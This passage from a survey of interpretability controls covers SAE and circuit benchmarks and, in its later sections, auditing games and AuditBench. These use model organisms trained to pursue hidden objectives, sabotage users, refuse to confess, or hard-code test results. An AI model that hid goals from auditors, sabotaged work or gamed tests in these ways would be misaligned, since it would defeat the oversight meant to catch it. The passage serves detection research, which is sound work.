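The first possibility also affects features that have a label. If Swiss-Prot lists only half of the sites of some kind, a feature that finds every site and nothing else will have a precision of 0.5 and an F₁ score of 0.67. Simon and Zou suggest using such apparent errors to fill in missing annotations. Researchers could test that idea by deleting some known labels from a copy of the database, then counting how many the features restore and how many false ones they add.

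An intervention can show that a model uses a feature, even if biologists have no name for it. Setlur and colleagues report that removing geometric features shifted ESM-2's predicted contact maps in the direction the features' descriptions implied. This is evidence that the model uses those features, which matching them to Swiss-Prot annotations could not provide.

### Curve detectors

The best-known control in image models came from studying the network itself. An early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curves, each most strongly at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) combined several kinds of evidence to show what these neurons do.

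Cammarata and colleagues generated images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They also drew artificial curves with different radii, orientations, colours and textures, and found that the neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and largely ignore colour and texture. To check whether each neuron had a second, unrelated function, they sorted real images by how strongly each image activated it. The weaker responses were to edges and angles, which they regard as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves.

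A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explained how the network computes these responses. The researchers worked out the algorithm from the network's weights and used it to build artificial curve neurons by hand. The artificial neurons responded approximately like the real ones to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the algorithm, because they set the weights themselves and a misunderstanding would probably have made the artificial neurons behave differently.

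*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used these neurons to test SAEs and repeated the experiment with drawn curves on the SAE's features. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no neuron existed.

Before the test, Gorton had to make sure that the network was the same InceptionV1 studied in earlier work, because a widely used copy had small differences in a normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. The evidence for a control applies only to the exact network studied, so a laboratory that reuses a control should first repeat a known result on its own copy.

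The matches with known neurons are a fair test, since an SAE isn't built to favor single neurons and could have mixed the curves together. But researchers found the curve detectors by examining neurons one by one, so the matches can't show that SAEs find more than that method does. Curves may also be an easy case. Gorton trained the SAE on only one branch of the layer, and a later check showed that curve features are among those most concentrated in that branch, while many other features seem to be spread over several. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples but doesn't count how many of the known detectors the SAE missed.

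A control can expose a fault in a method. Earlier researchers had found a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, and they suspected that it combined two separate detectors. The SAE split it into two single-curve features, as expected, but also produced a third that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, although a stronger penalty might also split a feature that the network represents as one.

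The features that fill the gaps are the most interesting result but have the least support. They respond to drawn curves as a curve detector should, but a feature that only sums the two neighbouring detectors might do the same, since the sum can peak halfway between them. The weekday ring raised the same problem, because points between the known days did not turn out to represent times in between. A researcher could test this by removing the two neighbouring neurons' contribution to the feature and measuring its response to the drawn curves again. If it still responds most strongly to the missing orientation, the information must come from other neurons in the layer.

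## Structures built in by construction

Every control so far has needed evidence that a model represents the target structure. Researchers can avoid gathering most of this evidence by building the structure themselves. They then know what is present and what is absent, which nobody knows about a naturally trained network. But artificial structures are less realistic, so a method may succeed or fail on them for reasons that don't apply to natural ones. The constructions below range from vectors generated without a network to ordinary image classifiers trained on altered images.

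### Vectors made from known features

An SAE takes vectors as its input, so researchers can test one without a network. They choose a set of feature directions, decide at random which features are active in each sample, draw a strength for each active feature and add everything up:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature *i*. The feature's strength *c*ᵢ is zero in most samples, and *b* is a constant offset.

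For example, three features in two dimensions could have directions *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with no offset. If features 1 and 2 are active, each with strength 5, and feature 3 is off, the sample is (5, 5). The SAE receives only those two numbers, while the researcher keeps a record of the directions and the active features. Three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, and here *d*₃ overlaps with both *d*₁ and *d*₂. The projection of (5, 5) onto *d*₃ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the inactive feature looks stronger than either active one. Packing more features into a space than it has dimensions is called *superposition*, and many researchers think language models do this.

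*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The cosine between a feature's direction and that of its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The most common features are active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. An average sample has 34 active features.

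The features also depend on each other. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not. In the same way, "golden retriever" implies "dog", and "dog" excludes "bird". Some other features tend to appear together because of weak random correlations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE. They measure success with two scores. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each learned direction *w*ⱼ with a different true direction *d*ᵢ, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and averages the absolute cosines:

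$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

*L* is the number of learned features and *N* the number of true ones. The floor for MCC is roughly 0.15, since a random direction would be about that close to the nearest true feature. The other score, F₁, treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. An SAE can learn the right directions but activate them too readily, which would give it a high MCC and a poor F₁.

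The SAEs' best F₁ was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same vectors averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was linearly available and the SAEs missed some of it. Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar gap in language models, but they did not know the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced other patterns known from language models. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two leading types of SAE, performed almost equally well. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct each vector from short initial portions of their feature list as well as the whole list, learned the best features despite reconstructing the vectors poorly.

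These matches are encouraging, but they don't show that the patterns have the same causes in language models. Matryoshka training pushes general features to the front of the list, which suits data built from trees of general and specific features. Running the test on data without the trees would show how much of the Matryoshka advantage comes from that fit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. Their data support the narrower claim that SAEs would fall short even if the assumption were true. In a real model, the assumption could also be false, which would add to the failure.

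### A good reconstruction from the wrong features

The benchmark's most useful result concerns *matching pursuit* SAEs, which choose features one at a time. The SAE picks the feature with the largest projection, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the process on what remains.

Suppose such an SAE has learned the three directions in the example above and receives (5, 5). It picks feature 3 first, with a strength of 7, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Then it picks feature 1, with a strength of 0.8. The reconstruction after two steps is (5, 5.6), and the squared error is less than 1% of the squared length of the original. But the SAE assigns the greatest strength to an inactive feature, gives feature 1 less than a fifth of its true strength, and misses feature 2.

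Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied crowding by changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. As crowding increased, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors better, but their MCC and F₁ got worse. Reconstruction got worse for the other types of SAE, so matching pursuit SAEs would have ranked first on that measure alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that matching pursuit SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between features.

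Chanin had already found that matching pursuit SAEs trained on a language model reconstruct activations well but do badly on standard benchmarks. There was no ground truth to check the SAEs against, so the benchmarks could have been at fault.

### Checking the benchmarks against the truth

Some of them were. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. Three of them could run on synthetic vectors:

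- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on a handful of SAE features to predict whether a concept is present.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the SAE features that matter most to a probe for one class, and measures how much more that probe suffers than probes for related classes.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always coincide, then removes the SAE features linked to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

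Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the synthetic vectors and compared their ranking on each test with their ranking by MCC. The SAEs had room for 4,096 features, so he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. Tasks about rarer features served as negative controls, on which a good test should not rank the better SAEs higher. The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Each setting is the number of SAE features that the test uses or removes.

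| Test and settings | Smallest setting | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, common features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, rare features (1, 4, 16) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Only sparse probing passed. TPP did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting of 10, and at every setting it tracked quality better on the negative controls than on the features the SAEs should have learned. SCR looked good at 10, but the ranking reversed at larger settings.

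SCR also failed a positive control. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and strengths. Any measure of quality should rank this SAE first, but at the usual setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing has weaknesses too. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single common features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can hardly separate good SAEs from very good ones. The score also doesn't depend on the directions that the SAE uses for reconstruction. When Chanin shuffled those directions in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. It presumably correlates with MCC, which measures those directions, because training improves an SAE's encoder and decoder together. An SAE with a good encoder could therefore score well even if its decoder were bad.

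The verdicts on TPP and SCR rest on evidence from a real model as well as synthetic data. Chanin also tracked four SAEs as they trained on Gemma 2 2B. TPP scores calculated by removing 50 or more features fell during training for all four SAEs, and SCR scores at the usual setting fell for two. A measure of quality should not usually fall as an SAE learns.

Synthetic vectors couldn't be used to check every test. RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on, and automated interpretation needs text. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. The 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues also consist of text, though they gave the most reliable test on real models by Chanin's other criteria, such as giving the same score when repeated.

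The synthetic results also depend on the data's settings. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with MCC at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 among trained SAEs. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking would lower a perfect correlation to 0.90. The correlation for sparse probing on rare features, the negative control, ranged from 0.13 to 0.73. Chanin's explanation is that when rare features are active often enough, a probe can detect them through common features that accompany them. A negative control that works with one set of frequencies may therefore fail with another.

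### Programs compiled into weights

Synthetic vectors contain features but no computation, so they can't test methods that look for circuits. Circuits that researchers found by hand are an imperfect substitute, because they may contain mistakes, and a method could then be marked wrong for a correct result. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, checked the published GPT-2 Small circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, and found that some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it.

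*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in a small language called RASP, which has two kinds of operation. One computes a new value at each position separately, like a transformer's MLP layers. The other selects positions and averages their values, like an attention head.

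One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", it first marks each "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations, showing which ones use the results of others.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using hand-designed weights.
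4. Assign these parts to layers, so that every value is ready before another part needs it.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the activations, at right angles to those of all other variables.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model for this program has 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one the fraction. A researcher can look up the layer where each variable first appears, so a probe that finds the mark before the first MLP, or fails to find it afterwards, has given a checkable result. (Before that MLP, the probe could still read the mark's value from the token itself, so the test has to target the mark's own dimension.)

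Such weights are very different from those of a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that most weights and activations are zero, no features are in superposition, and the model uses only a small part of its activations. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers. A method could find many of these circuits just by listing the nonzero components.

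Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more natural by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The model for counting "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But a compressed model that sorts numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy while the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, and the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. The compiler's description of how the original sorts numbers was no longer exact for the compressed model.

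### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. They trained the models by gradient descent but constrained the training so that each would contain a chosen circuit. For 85 of the models, the circuit came from a Tracr program.

To impose the constraint, the researchers assign each part of the program to a component of the network, then run the network on one input while giving one component the activations it would have on another. For example, if the component that marks each "x" receives its activations from a different text, the network should output the same fractions as the program would with the marks from that text. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs.

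Geiger and colleagues introduced this kind of training, but it does not prevent unassigned components from contributing to the task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that these components did affect the output, so they added a penalty for any change in the output when an unassigned component receives activations from another input. With this stricter training, no single unassigned component in the 16 main models changed the output in more than 9% of swaps, and most had no effect.

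The circuits are less certain when several components change at once. Replacing all the components outside the circuit with their average activations left accuracy at 100% in two of the 16 models but below 65% in four. In the model that computes the fraction of "x", none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 29% stayed within 0.1. Changing so many components may push a network into states it never normally reaches, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues regard as a common problem with such tests. Another possible explanation is that training swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so several could have learned to stand in for each other. To discourage this in 69 models added later, the researchers swapped a random half of the unassigned components together. Methods and scores based on single swaps are therefore safer for anyone using the main 16 models as ground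 truth.

The trained models look more natural than the Tracr models. In one comparison, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weight distribution of an ordinarily trained model was 0.16 for the trained model and 6.87 for the Tracr model, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC intervenes on connections and discards those that hardly affect the output. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and an edgewise version learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant of edge attribution patching uses integrated gradients, as does one of the methods for DNA models.

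Each model's score was the AUROC for distinguishing connections in the circuit from those outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other methods. The middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no advantage.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
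| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly outperformed plain edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, on circuits found by hand and a few compiled ones, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the larger set of known circuits added information. The researchers conclude that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because the difference was not significant. But a p-value of 0.10 on 16 models doesn't establish that the two are equal. Pawel and colleagues made the same point about null results in cancer biology. The evidence is compatible with equal performance or a modest advantage for ACDC.

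### Planted cues in images

Before compiled transformers, researchers built known structure into image classifiers by changing the training data. Lindner and colleagues trace the approach to Yang and Kim (2019) and Adebayo and colleagues (2020), who made image backgrounds correlate with the labels, and to Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), who reassigned labels to similar effect. The researchers wanted a known cue against which to check attribution methods, which score how much each part of an image contributes to the classifier's output.

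Suppose every dog in the training pictures is on a beach and every cat is in a forest. A classifier trained on them can use the background as a shortcut. If it then labels a cat on a beach as a dog, the background influenced its prediction more than the animal did, and a sound attribution method should highlight the beach.

Planting a cue in the backgrounds of animal images doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it, since the classifier could learn the animals' shapes instead. Researchers can check by swapping the backgrounds, just as they can scramble a motif to test whether a DNA model relies on it. They can also reassign the labels so that only the cue predicts them. A classifier that then labels new images accurately must be using the cue.

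This approach is more realistic than the others because the network learns in the ordinary way, but it provides less ground truth. The experimenter knows that the background matters, but not which neurons detect it or how much the dog's ears still matter, so a method that highlights both the beach and the ears may be right. Lindner and colleagues note that only part of such a model has a known interpretation, whereas all of a compiled model does.

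### When failure on an artificial model counts

A method may succeed on all these controls and still fail on a naturally trained model. Lindner and colleagues accept this and call evaluation on compiled models a "minimum bar". InterpBench provides some evidence of this problem. ACDC ranked connections at least as well on the Tracr models as on the more natural ones in all but five cases, which suggests that its scores on compiled models overstate how well it works on more natural models.

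Defenders of artificial controls reply that failure is still informative. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't find circuits in a large language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say much the same about SAEs that fail on data made to suit them. In terms of sensitivity, the argument assumes that

$$s_{\text{natural}} \le s_{\text{artificial}}$$

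If an artificial model is at least as easy as a natural one in every respect that matters to a method, then a method that detects 30% of the structures in the artificial model will detect at most 30% in the natural one, and its null results there will be weak evidence that a structure is absent. But a simpler model can still be harder if it violates an assumption of the method that natural models satisfy.

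Some of the poor scores on InterpBench may be a side effect of how its models were built. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small. This may be because they trained the models until every swap gave the right result, which ordinary training doesn't require. If small gradients caused the poor scores, the scores are weak evidence of how the methods would do on GPT-2. However, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did well on the same models, and other researchers had already reported problems with the plain version. The case against the plain version therefore doesn't rest on this benchmark alone, and it is stronger than the case against subnetwork probing. Training the same circuits to a slightly lower standard, so that the gradients stay larger, would help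 show whether small gradients caused the poor scores.

The synthetic vectors could also be too hard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They calculate that even ten trillion random features would be less crowded in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions. A method that fails only because of crowding might therefore work on a larger language model. This is a weak defence of matching pursuit SAEs, which also did badly on benchmarks with a real language model.

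The directions in the synthetic data are close to random, so "golden retriever" would have a direction unrelated to that of "dog". A method that finds specific features by searching near general ones could therefore fail completely on the synthetic vectors, even though it would work well on real models if they place related concepts close together. The researchers acknowledge that they don't model such geometry. To test the method fairly, they would have to regenerate the data with each child feature's direction tilted towards its parent's and see whether the method still fails.

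## Behaviours implanted by fine-tuning

Researchers use some interpretability tools to find out what a model tends to do, rather than where it stores a variable. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot flatters its users or quietly favours one country, without knowing which to look for. The usual controls for such tools are *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to show a chosen behaviour. Researchers make them by *fine-tuning* a finished language model, which means training it further on a small body of data about the behaviour. The auditor then investigates the model without knowing which behaviour the researchers chose.

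Researchers know a model organism's behaviour because they trained it in, and they can measure how often it appears. But they don't know how the model represents the behaviour, whereas the trained circuits of InterpBench come with a description. A model organism is therefore a positive control for a tool that should reveal the behaviour. Like harmful intent in Gemma, it is a poor control for claims about how the model represents it, such as that a single SAE feature will stand for the behaviour. The model before fine-tuning can serve as a negative control, though it may have unusual behaviours of its own.

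### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an *auditing game*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, getting high scores from the system that rated its answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspecting SAE features helped.

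Four teams and one model are a small sample, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it has learned the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start from scratch as often as the researchers like.

A game whose only model is guilty also can't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent one. Anthropic has described a blind game with three models trained to sabotage their users' work and two harmless ones as negative controls, in which a human auditor and an automated agent decide which are which. An auditor who knew that there were three saboteurs would still guess the right three one time in ten. Anthropic did not train the saboteurs to hide, so the game tests whether an audit works in basic cases.

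### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of controls from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

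To check that fine-tuning had implanted the behaviours, the researchers tested each of the 56 models in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. This is like checking that Othello-GPT makes legal moves before looking for a representation of the board inside it.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. *Black-box* tools use only what the target writes, while *white-box* tools read or change its activations. After investigating, the agent made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the implanted behaviour. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

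| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and in each of them a helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. (Ten guesses leave room for luck, since flattery might be on an auditor's list before she has seen any model. The score of the same agent on the original Llama would give a floor for each behaviour.)

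Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the easier group, white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

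A researcher who tested white-box tools only on the easier group would have concluded that they help. The best tool, continuing raw text, worked on 86.6% of attempts in that group, partly because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. A model that learned flattery another way would have no such text to reproduce.

### A useful clue that the agent doesn't use

AuditBench scores a tool and an agent together, so a failure, unlike a failed probe, may mean that the tool revealed the behaviour but the agent didn't notice. One model was fine-tuned to write code that returns the expected test results when it can't solve a problem. SAE features on that model referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

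Agents also neglected tools, never using plain text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. Noisy tools could mislead them. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these false admissions.

Suppose a tool produces good evidence in 80% of cases and the agent draws the right conclusion from such evidence 40% of the time. If the agent has no other way to succeed, the measured success rate is 32%, which doesn't show whether the tool or the agent is the weaker part. As a positive control for the agent alone, researchers could give it a clue they know to be correct, in the tool's usual format, and measure how often it names the behaviour.

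On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, 8 of 16 using SAE features, and 14 of 16 using *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Traces readable on unrelated text

Part of a tool's success on a model organism may come from the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned version of a model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the implanted behaviour. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations *h*:

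$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}_x\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

This average revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. It should have contained little about that topic if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles it. Minder and colleagues translated the vectors into the words most strongly associated with them, and "Culinary" was among the top results for a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. They also added the vectors to the model's activations while it generated text. A model with an implanted preference for cats then began talking about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

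The researchers tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them, and for 82% without sending any prompts. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These percentages are based on a fairly loose definition of success. For the models with false facts, naming the topic was enough. The agent with five prompts earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for 30% of the models.

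Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do better on them by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. All three models they tried got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the traces are overfitting. The third had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted it.

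Traces of the training data's topic make narrowly fine-tuned models too easy as positive controls, because a tool can succeed by detecting the topic without detecting anything the model does. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no such trace. Tools are therefore probably less sensitive to habits that a model acquires during broad training than results on narrowly trained models suggest.

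*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) also warns against extending results from narrow fine-tuning to other settings, but it gives reasons not to discard those results. Companies sell narrowly fine-tuned models, and a future model with a tendency to scheme might show signs of it in unrelated contexts, much as the cake model shows signs of its fine-tuning. If so, the easy controls would resemble the real target in that respect, but nobody has such a model to compare them with.

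Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, but in some models it also weakened the implanted belief in the false facts. If a tool finds less in those models, the researcher can't tell whether that is because the misleading traces weakened or because the implanted behaviour did.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues addressed this problem by holding the strength of the behaviour roughly constant while they varied the training. They used three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They compared seven training methods, which differed in the kind of data, whether it included unrelated material, and whether the quirk was added in an extra step or as part of the model's original training. They used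 two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and repeated some runs, producing 61 models in total.

The researchers also trained 96 *students*, which are models that learn by imitating the answers of a model that already has the quirk. Each student imitated a model built on the other base model.

For each model, Szablewski and colleagues measured the *quirk expression rate*, the share of responses that show the quirk when the prompt calls for it. Suppose a model trained with one method mentions submarines in 90% of military conversations, and a model trained with another does so in 30%. If a tool works better on the first, the reason may simply be that the first model shows the quirk more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until the rates for each quirk were close. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of a reference model's rate, and the exceptions were some of the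 cake models trained on documents, which were slightly lower.

The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in conversations that should not trigger them, and found an average rate of 0.14% across the trained models. They left one group of submarine models out of the main results because the quirk was visible in ordinary output, so a white-box tool could have been credited with finding something anyone could see.

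They then compared four white-box techniques:

- Activation oracles answered questions about the activations.
- *Steering* added the average activation difference while the model wrote, as Minder and colleagues had done, and an investigator read the resulting text.
- The *logit lens* translated that difference into the words it would favour if it came from the model's last layer.
- The *Jacobian lens* did the same with a correction for how representations change from layer to layer.

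SAEs gave too little signal to include.

Even when models with the same quirk expressed it at matched rates, the techniques' scores varied widely between them. The ranking of training methods by how hard the resulting models were to interpret rarely held across quirks or base models. The most consistent pattern was that models that acquired their quirk during original training were often among the hardest. A laboratory therefore can't identify the hardest training method once and reuse it for every later control.

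At matched expression rates, activation oracles identified the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1% on the trained models and 16.3% on students of those models. Average accuracy was lower on the students for every quirk and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the oracles do better on the trained models partly because those models' fine-tuning data was written in an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise ordinary text. If the difference in style is the whole explanation, about 60% of the oracles' success on trained models, (41.1 − 16.3) / 41.1, came from traces of the data rather than from the quirk. But imitation may also have led the students to represent the quirk differently, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

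If these accuracies were sensitivities and the false-positive rate were 5%, failing to detect a quirk would lower the probability that it is present only from 50% to 38% for the trained models and to 47% for the students.

The study also complicates the advice to mix in unrelated data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a consistent reduction, but they used different techniques and tested only models with false facts, so both results may be right. New models given the submarine quirk using synthetic data showed it as often as the original ones but were generally harder to interpret.

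Random variation in training seems too small to explain the differences. Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders barely changed the scores. However, most techniques already did badly on the cake quirk, so their scores had little room to vary. Repeating the test on the submarine quirk would be more convincing.

These results all come from models with about one billion parameters and harmless quirks. Larger models may represent a behaviour such as deception differently, and Szablewski and colleagues name this as the next thing to test. Their strongest results also relied on comparison with the original model. An auditor of a newly released model often has no equivalent, and without that comparison the pattern of scores across training methods was quite different.

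### Damaged models

Fine-tuning can also make a control too hard. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules. A typical model reads ten facts about a car and answers whether to buy it, following a rule that depends on one to four of those facts. The auditing agent sees the model's answers to ten examples, with or without the output of one tool, and has to predict the model's answers to other examples.

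The researchers also varied how much the models revealed about their own rules. A third of the models gave the true rule when asked for a reason, a third had no training in giving reasons, and a third confidently cited facts they had not used. Without this precaution, a white-box tool might seem to uncover a rule that the model would have stated if asked.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, no white-box tool beat asking them. When they didn't, gradient-based tools improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores reflected which facts drove the decision, whereas most other tools mainly picked up which facts were in the prompt.

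They argue, as the InterpBench paper does, that a tool that fails in such a favourable setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason for caution in *How to train your model organism*. They retrained 80 of the models that had learned no explanations, keeping each one's rule but changing the training method. The released versions had lost some of the original model's ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. Retraining repaired much of this. The logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the rule where general ability recovered most.

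Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from the Lottery. Two of the cake models both showed their quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in the model that answered normally. Across the 19 models, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So two models that show a quirk equally often aren't necessarily equally good controls.

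These are correlations, so the damage may not have caused the tools to fail. The relationship also doesn't always run in the same direction. In another set of models, with implanted medical biases, the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. A laboratory therefore can't correct a tool's score for damage with a simple formula, but it can at least measure the damage and treat failures on badly degraded models as weak evidence about healthy ones.

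### Behaviour that nobody implanted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses no fine-tuning. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to real users for surprising behaviour and then edits the prompts to find out what caused it.

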